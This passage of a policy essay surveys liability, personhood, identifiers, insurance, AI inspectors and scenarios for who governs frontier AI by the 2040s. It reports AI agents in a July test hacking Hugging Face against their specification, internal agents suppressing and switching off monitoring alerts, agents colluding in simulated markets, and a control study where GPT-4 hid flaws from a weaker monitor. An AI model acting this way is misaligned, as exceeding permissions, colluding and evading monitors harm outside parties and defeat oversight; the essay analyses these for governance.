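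**Product.** Under strict liability, a manufacturer generally has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Several plaintiffs already treat ChatGPT as a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims strict liability for a defective design and a failure to warn. Florida's attorney general also included strict liability in a June suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over designs they say endanger children and other vulnerable users.

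Those cases involve a chatbot that OpenAI offered to the public. The July attack fits product law less well, because one of the models was unreleased and the agents ran with safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for a test. Hugging Face's losses were also mainly cleanup costs, whereas product law usually requires physical injury or property damage. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, not companies such as Hugging Face.

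**Agent of a principal.** An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were pursuing their assigned goal of a high score, so under this rule OpenAI would probably be liable without proof of carelessness.

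Under this rule, a developer could pay less for a more dangerous failure. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a goal they had picked up in training, they would resemble the second bouncer, and OpenAI might owe nothing. The rule can also put the cost on the wrong principal. If a small shop asked an agent to find cheaper shipping and the agent broke into a courier's computers, the shop might have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could fix.

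Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make an AI system's developer liable, even if the developer was careful, when the system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the system intended the act or was careless.

A Canadian tribunal has already refused to treat an AI system as separately liable for its mistakes. In 2024 Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong advice its website chatbot had given about a refund. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

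A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, like corporations, which can own property, make contracts and be sued or prosecuted even though they have no minds. In the July case, a court would then have to decide whether the person was the underlying model, each of the 700 agents or the group. None of them had any money to pay damages, and enforcing an order to stop would depend on OpenAI, which controlled the computers.

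### Strict liability for developers

Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping wild animals. People who do these things must pay for the characteristic harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, because reasonable care doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI had a written specification forbidding the conduct that harmed Hugging Face, training meant to make its models follow that specification, and an isolated test environment. If those precautions were reasonable, a negligence claim would fail, and Hugging Face would bear the cost of OpenAI's experiment, in which it had no part.

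In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, describes the alternative to strict liability. Courts would ask whether the developer had been negligent or the attack was an unforeseeable accident. Supporters of this negligence test can argue that strict liability discourages useful work, since testing a model's ability to hack is a safety measure. But under strict liability a developer would pay only for harm outside the company, so it could keep testing and spend more on containment. Strict liability seems fairer here, because the developer chooses both the model and the test.

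Liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose an escape has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. The developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $900 billion, an expected loss of $90 million per escape. Weil therefore suggests that after a minor incident, courts should award punitive damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened.

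In this example, a victim who had lost $5 million would receive another $90 million, or 18 times the actual loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the actual loss or more would be constitutional, and it has since barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Fines set by statute would be a legally safer way to charge for the risk.

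### Agents that obey the law

While liability changes the incentives of companies, *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes changing how AI agents themselves behave. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. The paper warns of "AI henchmen" that would carry out any order from their principal. Today, a ruler who wants to arrest opponents illegally needs thousands of police officers to cooperate, and obedient software would remove that check.

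O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as older proposals required, because current models can read statutes and reason about them. A computer program has no legal duties today, so strictly speaking, an agent that breaks into a server on its own violates no law. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them any rights, and would let governments use only agents that had shown they follow the law.

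One objection to requiring AI agents to obey the law is that laws can be vague or unjust. An agent that obeyed every law in a dictatorship would help the dictator. Limiting the duty to core laws, such as those against murder, fraud and hacking, avoids much of this problem in a democracy, but not where the core laws are repressive. A more immediate problem is that OpenAI's specification already prohibited hacking, and its agents hacked anyway. Legal duties would give developers a clear target to train for and regulators a clear standard to test against, but developers would still lack a technique for making agents comply.

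### The argument for limited rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems that have their own goals and might resist human control. Such a system can't own anything or enforce a promise, and people are free to switch it off or retrain it. It therefore has little to lose by attacking first, and people who understand this have a reason to move against it first.

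The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. For humans, "attack" means switching off or retraining the system, and for the system it means disabling human control. Each pair gives the humans' payoff first.

| Humans | AI system | Without trade | With four years of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
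| Attack | Attacks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each would get if both kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. These rights would let AI systems and humans trade, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, because an attack would end the trade. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker, and each year of trade adds 1 to the value of peace. Peace is then worth more than attacking if trade lasts more than two years. A promise not to switch the system off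 would achieve less, because humans would not keep gaining from honoring it.

The table also shows that, even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The result also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If a very capable system could gain 20 from an attack, it would take more than 17 years of trade to make peace the better choice. If human work became worth so little that trade brought only 0.1 a year, it would take more than 20 years, even with the original payoff of 5 from an attack.

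Rights could also make AI systems harder to control. A system that owned property might challenge a shutdown order in court, or become rich enough to hire lobbyists. The proposal makes the most sense if governments lose the ability to restrain AI by force. The attack on Hugging Face gives little reason to adopt it now, because the agents were trying to get a test result and there is no sign that the right to own property would have changed what they did.

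### The argument against personhood

The best-known case against legal status for AI is *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Earlier that year, the European Parliament had suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which the European Commission never turned into law. Bryson and her colleagues accept that a legislature could grant this status, since legal personhood is whatever the law says it is. But they think it would be a mistake, because companies could use artificial persons to avoid responsibility and victims would have no effective way to hold those persons to account.

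Suppose a developer sets up an AI trader as a separate legal person with $1 million of its own, and the trader causes $50 million in losses. The victims recover $1 million, and the developer keeps whatever it earned from the arrangement. Something similar happened when the International Tin Council, an organization of governments, ran out of money in 1985. English courts held that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not make the member governments pay its debts.

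Corporations can shield their owners in the same way, and the law has partial remedies, such as capital requirements and lawsuits against owners who abuse the corporate form. Legislators could adopt these remedies for AI systems. But as long as a developer or operator can pay, giving AI systems legal status would create a problem that legislators could simply avoid. For present systems, Bryson and colleagues have the better argument. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems that no company controls any longer.

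Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Some of these laws also cover animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws don't affect California's suit, because the defendants are companies. They also may not keep AI systems from acting through a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows a limited liability company that has no human members and is run by software under its operating agreement. A state that wanted to close this gap would have to require a responsible human in every company.

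### Registries, identifiers and insurance

Liability depends on knowing whom to sue. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without finding out whose model was behind them. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for agents to show the people and systems they deal with. An agent opening a bank account, for example, could present a signed code. The bank would look up the code to see which company operated the agent, which model it used and whom to contact in an emergency. The bank could refuse an agent with no identifier.

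This would work much like license plates and has the same weakness, since an escaped agent has no reason to show its identifier while breaking into a server. Identifiers would be most useful for agents that do ordinary business, and would also make unidentified agents stand out. Developers would also need to keep detailed logs so that investigators could match the traces of an attack with a particular test. Because a developer can start or delete 1,200 agents in a moment, a registry should make the operator responsible for them. Törnberg also concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organizations.

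Weil wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance from the time they begin using a model internally, or earlier, because the July attack came from a test. Insurers would do some of a regulator's work by inspecting developers' safeguards and charging more for weak ones. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there have been few. They also avoid risks that could produce thousands of claims at once, as a flaw in one widely used model might.

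The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each American nuclear plant to buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion, which gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each one's share of a similar pool would be large, and Congress would still have to decide who pays for a disaster that exhausted it.

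### Rules for populations of agents

The July attack was the work of a group. Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that well-behaved individual agents won't be enough if large numbers of them interact under bad rules. He offers seven principles for designing institutions for them, and illustrates each with scientific research by AI agents:

- Reciprocal contributions: an operator that wants to publish papers must earn credits by reviewing the work of others.
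- Accountable authority: agents become editors because of their record, and others can appeal against their decisions.
- Separate functions: one process decides whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves.
- Independent judgment: reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and give their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
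- Criticism and correction: publication is provisional, and agents earn rewards for finding mistakes.
- Human direction: people set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods.
- Adaptation: people monitor how agents respond to the rules and revise them.

Most of these principles come from research on human institutions, and AI agents differ from people. An agent can be copied or replaced, so a bad reputation may not deter it. A thousand agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The principles can also conflict. For example, open records help people hold agents to account, but they can also help agents coordinate without permission.

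Törnberg therefore proposes experiments in which matched populations of agents have the same models, tasks and resources but work under different rules. To test two rules together, researchers could create four groups, with reviewing either compulsory or voluntary and reviewers either working separately or conferring. They would give each group papers with known errors and count how many of the errors it catches. They would also record whether the agents keep to their assigned goals and resist unauthorized coordination, because a rule might make a group more productive but less obedient.

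Such experiments are hard to run on human societies, because societies with different rules also have different people. Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, as an illustration, but he hasn't yet reported such a comparison. He discloses that he runs the journal, so others should try to replicate anything he finds there.

Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov, Federico Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act as competing firms in simulated markets, where they could gain by limiting output together. Telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. When a separate system monitored them and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to about 6%. The result suggests that written rules do little without enforcement. It gives some reason for optimism, though agents in a small simulated market are much easier to monitor than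 agents spread across the internet.

### AI systems that supervise AI systems

Regulators will need AI to check AI systems, if only because there is so much material to review. A person who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from July would need about 29 working weeks. A model could sort them in hours and pass the suspicious ones to an investigator.

Governments have made serious mistakes with much simpler software. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software decided without human involvement, and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. A regulator that let an AI inspector impose fines or halt a model would risk similar errors.

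An AI inspector might also miss breaches. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A regulator might buy its inspector from one of the companies it regulates, and the inspector could share the blind spots of the system it is checking. If two inspectors each miss 10% of breaches, only 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% will when they miss the same ones.

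One precaution is to check a model's work with an older, weaker model that is unlikely to be able to deceive its users. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues told GPT-4 to hide flaws in its code, then used GPT-3.5 to check it and had people review some of the most suspicious code. This worked considerably better than simpler checks. The method becomes less useful as the gap in ability between the models grows, because the weaker model may not understand the stronger one's work.

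Regulators can also measure how well an AI inspector performs. They could plant 50 known breaches in a developer's logs, without telling the developer or the inspector, and count how many the inspector reports. Staff could also reread a random sample of the files it cleared. If they found no breaches in 300 files, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the cleared files contained one. Both checks assume that people can recognize a breach, so an agency that replaced its own experts with the AI could no longer test it.

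## Which institution leads under which future

By the mid-2040s, the main authority over frontier AI could be a civilian regulator, an intelligence service, an industry-funded body, an international agency, or nobody. Researchers have mostly explored these outcomes through scenarios, which are better at exposing an institution's weaknesses than at predicting which institution will lead.

### Three scenario studies

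The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues also published as a paper, *Advanced AI* (2025). The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its rivals. The researchers discarded any of the 512 possible sets of answers that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from outside the industry commented on the drafts. The researchers set a cutoff of April 2025 and decided not to assign likelihoods.

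In "Plateau", progress stalls and cheap, narrow tools spread. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate with capable agents. In "Diplomacy", a major incident slows the growth of AI training, while in "Arms Race", governments back rival projects in the United States and China. In "Takeoff", AI automates AI research until superintelligent systems emerge. Each scenario has two endings.

One of the Plateau endings shows how readers can use a story to test an institution. In December 2027 a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of attacks. NATO expands its cyber defense center, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into a police force with emergency powers. The EU's AI Office doesn't appear in the story. An official in Brussels could reasonably ask whether the Office should have emergency powers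 of its own, or at least a plan for working with ENISA.

Events have already diverged from the Plateau scenario, in which investment dries up and progress flattens by late 2026. In late 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $900 billion in spending commitments and METR found that AI research was speeding up. Plateau now deserves less weight, though this doesn't discredit the method, since nobody claimed that the scenario was likely.

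Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, starts by comparing existing rules in four other fields on five scales: how centralized they are, how strictly they are enforced, how easily they change, how much control private companies have, and how many social concerns they cover. He then looks for signs of each in the first decade of AI policy.

| Field | Who leads | Enforcement | Where Schiff sees it in AI |
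|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Governments, through a UN agency | Strong | Strict safety tests and large fines |
| Climate change | Governments, companies and civil society together | Weak, though monitoring is better | Shared principles that each country applies in its own way |
| Organic food | Mostly private companies and certifiers | Inconsistent | Private auditors and voluntary codes |
| Open-source software | Technical experts and volunteers | No formal enforcement, but open code | Published code and transparency reports |

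Schiff concludes that AI governance is closest to the climate model, at least in the near term. The UN panel and Dialogue fit that model well, since they have produced reports and discussion but no obligations. Two of his other observations are now out of date. He wrote that people less often think of state and local governments as having the expertise to manage AI, but California has since proposed the most detailed shutdown power in the United States. He also wrote that the public cared less about AI than about other issues, but AI and data centers weighed heavily with many voters in November.

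OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* summarizes a paper in the journal *AI & Society* that combines possible developments in world politics, AI and the climate into four scenarios for 2045. In the first, corporations have displaced governments, and one has taken over parts of the US armed forces. The second has loose cooperation and restraint in AI, and the third has formal international institutions and rapid AI growth. In the fourth, an elected world government decides which AI projects to pursue.

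Four political systems, three levels of emissions and four paths for AI make 48 possible combinations, but the paper has stories for only four. Readers therefore can't tell whether formal institutions would cause rapid AI growth or whether the researchers chose to pair the two.

### What scenarios can't show

*International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2024), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes its scenarios as "discussion tools" that don't aim to predict the future. The number of scenarios with a given outcome therefore doesn't measure how likely that outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out a world with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because the harmless version is unlikely.

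The choice of variables also determines what readers notice. OECD (2024) sorts four futures by how well they achieve safety and inclusion, which reveals little about who would be in charge. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) warns that popular accounts of AI's future carry hidden assumptions about risk and can narrow the policies governments consider. Officials can partly avoid this by testing a proposed law against scenarios from groups that disagree.

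### How long governments take

Legislators have usually taken a decade or more to regulate a dangerous technology. The table shows the time from each technology's practical beginning to the first US law that let federal officials license or approve its private use.

| Technology | Practical beginning | Federal licensing or approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | First reactor, December 1942 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1954 | 12 |
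| Aviation | First powered flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 |
| Medicines | Bayer's aspirin, 1899 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 39 |

The figures depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. People took medicines for thousands of years before aspirin, and the US government kept control of reactors before 1954. Nuclear power did not get a regulator separate from the agency that promoted it until January 1975, 32 years after the first reactor.

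Some of the delay came from waiting for a disaster. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the new law was in place within nine months. Schiff calls such a catastrophe a "focusing event". Congress already had a draft in 1937, which supports Wiblin's advice to write good AI laws before a severe incident.

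By these standards the European Union was quick. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 63 months later. But AI also improved faster than aircraft did. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it doubles nine times in 63 months:

63 ÷ 7 = 9, and 2^9 = 512

If it doubles every four months, it does so nearly sixteen times:

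63 ÷ 4 = 15.75, and 2^15.75 ≈ 55,000

If models could complete one-minute tasks at the start, they would be able to complete tasks of about eight and a half hours at the slower rate, or about 920 hours (23 working weeks) at the faster rate.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the pace changed during those years and task length mainly measures well-specified software work. Legislators also wrote much of the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so those rules took closer to 44 months. Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A duty to report incidents remains useful as models improve, but a fixed compute threshold soon fails to cover the models it was meant for.

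Schiff points out that governments responded to generative AI fairly fast in some ways, by changing the draft AI Act and founding safety institutes. The British institute opened within a year of ChatGPT's release but still can't order a developer to do anything. Governments can evidently hire experts within months but take years to give them legal powers.

CFG recommends putting more technical experts throughout government, revising policies faster and pairing scenarios with numerical projections. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) argues that regulators will also need AI tools to keep up, but that handing decisions to AI without clear rules would be dangerous. AI could help an agency draft a test or sort thousands of public comments in a day, but it would do less to shorten the time politicians need to reach a deal.

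### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers governments that decide to halt or slow frontier AI but prepare too late. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. He assumes that governments would ban training above a compute limit, gather chips into monitored data centers, track new chips and restrict research that weakens the limit. He lists 15 developments that could undermine this plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

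| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Ways to fool chip monitors |
| The training limit | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI or longer running times | Training across scattered computers; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
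| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world or a US–China war | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The plan limits training because training is much easier to control than use is. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a handful can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. By his count, eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to such a model.

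He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOPs would take a little over four years at the lowest rate and less than 14 months at the highest, so a government that doesn't know the rate can't know how long it has to act.

Barnett argues that time is running out because chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales, researchers are getting better at training models on scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research and build more capable systems. These trends are real, but he doesn't measure how close any of them is to making restraint impossible. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. This is a good argument for modest precautions such as tracking chips, but a weaker one for burdensome precautions,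 because the same uncertainty would justify them at almost any date.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is another weakness. It includes models that substantially help develop a more dangerous successor, yet he would let existing models keep running because he considers them safe. Three months after his paper, METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that counts as substantial help, the models Barnett wants to prevent may already exist. His plan needs a measurable limit on models' research ability, which METR's work could help set.

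Some of his recommendations could also make other problems worse. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but the cloud companies would gain influence, and corporate lobbying is one of the 15 threats he lists. He describes the measures as fairly cheap without estimating their cost.

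He may be too pessimistic about politics. He fears that people will come to depend on AI and oppose any restraint. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites opinion research showing strong support for regulation, even when it is described as slowing potential benefits, and suggests that capping the rate of progress may become an effective policy.

Barnett sets a demanding standard by seeking enough certainty to prevent even one dangerous model, and he accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for less certainty. A government that could no longer enforce a complete ban might still slow the largest developers, punish careless ones and make them pay for damage.

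### Forecasts by European experts

None of the three scenario studies estimates the likelihood of a new agency or treaty. The closest thing to a published forecast is *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on the future of European AI policy. Most expected that within a decade AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it. They thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons.

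Respondents disagreed about whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcement agency. Thirty-four percent thought the AI Act's risk-based approach was likely to prove future-proof, 24% thought it unlikely and 43% were neutral. They gave these answers before the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The five futures below therefore have no probabilities attached. A country could move from one to another, and different countries could be in different ones at the same time.

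### National regulators in rival blocs

This future requires the least change from the present. It would follow from incidents serious enough to make each major power pass laws but not serious enough to make rivals trust one another. The AI Office would lead in Europe and the Cyberspace Administration in China. A Commerce Department office would lead in the United States if Congress created one. Smaller countries would take their tests and technology from one bloc or the other.

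Each regulator could act firmly at home but would have limited reach abroad, a limit Ansari observes in national regulation generally. The main danger is that every government would exempt work it considered essential to staying ahead. An American regulator might strictly test public chatbots but not an internal model that designs weapons, because officials assumed China was building one too. By 2045, a dozen countries could have well-staffed regulators while the riskiest projects went unchecked.

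One sign of this future would be an act of Congress that gave a federal regulator permanent funding and access to internal models. Another would be governments refusing test results from the rival bloc, so that a company had to repeat the same safety test in Brussels and Shanghai.

### Security agencies in control

If an AI attack blacked out several cities, or a foreign government stole a leading model, authority could shift to defense and intelligence agencies within weeks. These agencies already have secure buildings and staff with clearances.

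Nuclear energy is a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and materials secret by default and gave the US government ownership of reactors and their fuel. A civilian commission was formally in charge, but much of its work was making weapons.

In the United States, the National Security Council would probably coordinate policy while the Defense Department or the National Security Agency inspected developers. This arrangement could start from the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. Other governments are also studying the subject. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

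Security agencies would be good at protecting model weights from spies. The main danger is that an agency that wanted AI for hacking or surveillance would also decide, in secret, whether that AI was safe. Legislators might never learn that one of its models had escaped from a test. The agency might also try to stop an escaped model with drastic measures. Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research organization, of measures such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. He adds that even these might fail, since some data centers have shielding.

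Two early signs would be governments classifying the safety test results that developers now publish, and incident reports starting to go to defense or intelligence agencies instead of civilian ones. The United States has taken a step toward the second, since a senior Defense Department official is building the federal reporting system.

### Industry bodies under light supervision

If several years passed without a catastrophe and Congress stayed deadlocked, developers might persuade the government to leave most regulation to them. A private standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would then lead, with a small public agency approving its rules. A weaker version would resemble Schiff's organic food model, in which some producers choose the auditors who certify them.

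The main danger is that the companies would become too important to punish. Suppose three developers' models ran a country's tax office, hospitals and air defenses. The supervising agency might have the legal power to suspend one of the models, but doing so would shut down public services. The company could win concessions just by pointing this out. AI World describes a similar ending for the Big AI scenario, "Silicon blackmail", in which companies use their monopolies to extract unfair concessions from governments. Barnett expects dependence on AI and company influence to reinforce each other.

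Two signs would be fairly easy to observe. One would be the standards body going five years without failing or delaying a model from any of its largest funders, even though outside researchers had found serious faults in some of those models. The other would be the public agency accepting the body's certificates without employing anyone who could repeat the tests.

### An international agency

The most likely trigger for an international agency is a disaster that frightens Washington and Beijing at the same time. The lead institution would be an inspectorate whose board both governments could accept. The Centre for Future Generations sets a high bar for such an agreement, requiring at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to accept binding limits on the most dangerous models.

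Nuclear diplomacy suggests that an international AI agency could take a long time to establish. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. If AI caused a comparable shock in 2028, the same intervals would produce an agency in 2040 and a treaty in 2053. For such an agency to matter by the mid-2040s, diplomacy would have to move much faster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews doubts about the comparison, including that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond and that private companies play a larger part in AI than in nuclear technology.

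The main danger is that a pause breaks down. In "Unstable Pause", one of the two Diplomacy endings, competition drives a new round of larger training runs. Chipmakers might have kept producing chips during the pause, and researchers might have found better algorithms, so developers could advance very quickly once the pause ended. The agency would have to prepare for that from the start, for example by keeping control of stored chips.

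One sign would be the United States and China exchanging lists of data-center locations, as Barnett recommends, especially if each side could check some of the other's entries. Another would be both countries requiring new chips to report their location, using a design that engineers from both had examined.

### No effective regulator

This future could come about without anyone choosing it. Better algorithms could let small groups train dangerous models, or a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights before anyone understood what it could do. Automated research might also produce several years' worth of progress before an agency could finish one investigation. The laws and regulators in the previous futures could all still exist, but they would no longer control the AI systems that mattered.

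No institution would lead. Courts and insurers would deal with the damage afterward, and companies would sell protection to those who could afford it. The corporate world in the *AI & Society* paper is an extreme version of this, in which a single security company controls some former government forces.

The main danger is a mistake that nobody can undo. If thousands of people had copies of a model that could help design a virus, a government could punish those it caught but couldn't recall the model. It would have to rely on defenses such as stockpiled vaccines, checks on synthetic DNA orders and faster repairs to vulnerable software. These defenses are worth building in any of the five futures because they work even when the regulator has failed.

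A warning sign would be a startup or university reproducing the previous year's best model with a few hundred chips. A clearer one would be if a government ordered a dangerous model shut down and then learned that copies were still running on computers it couldn't locate.
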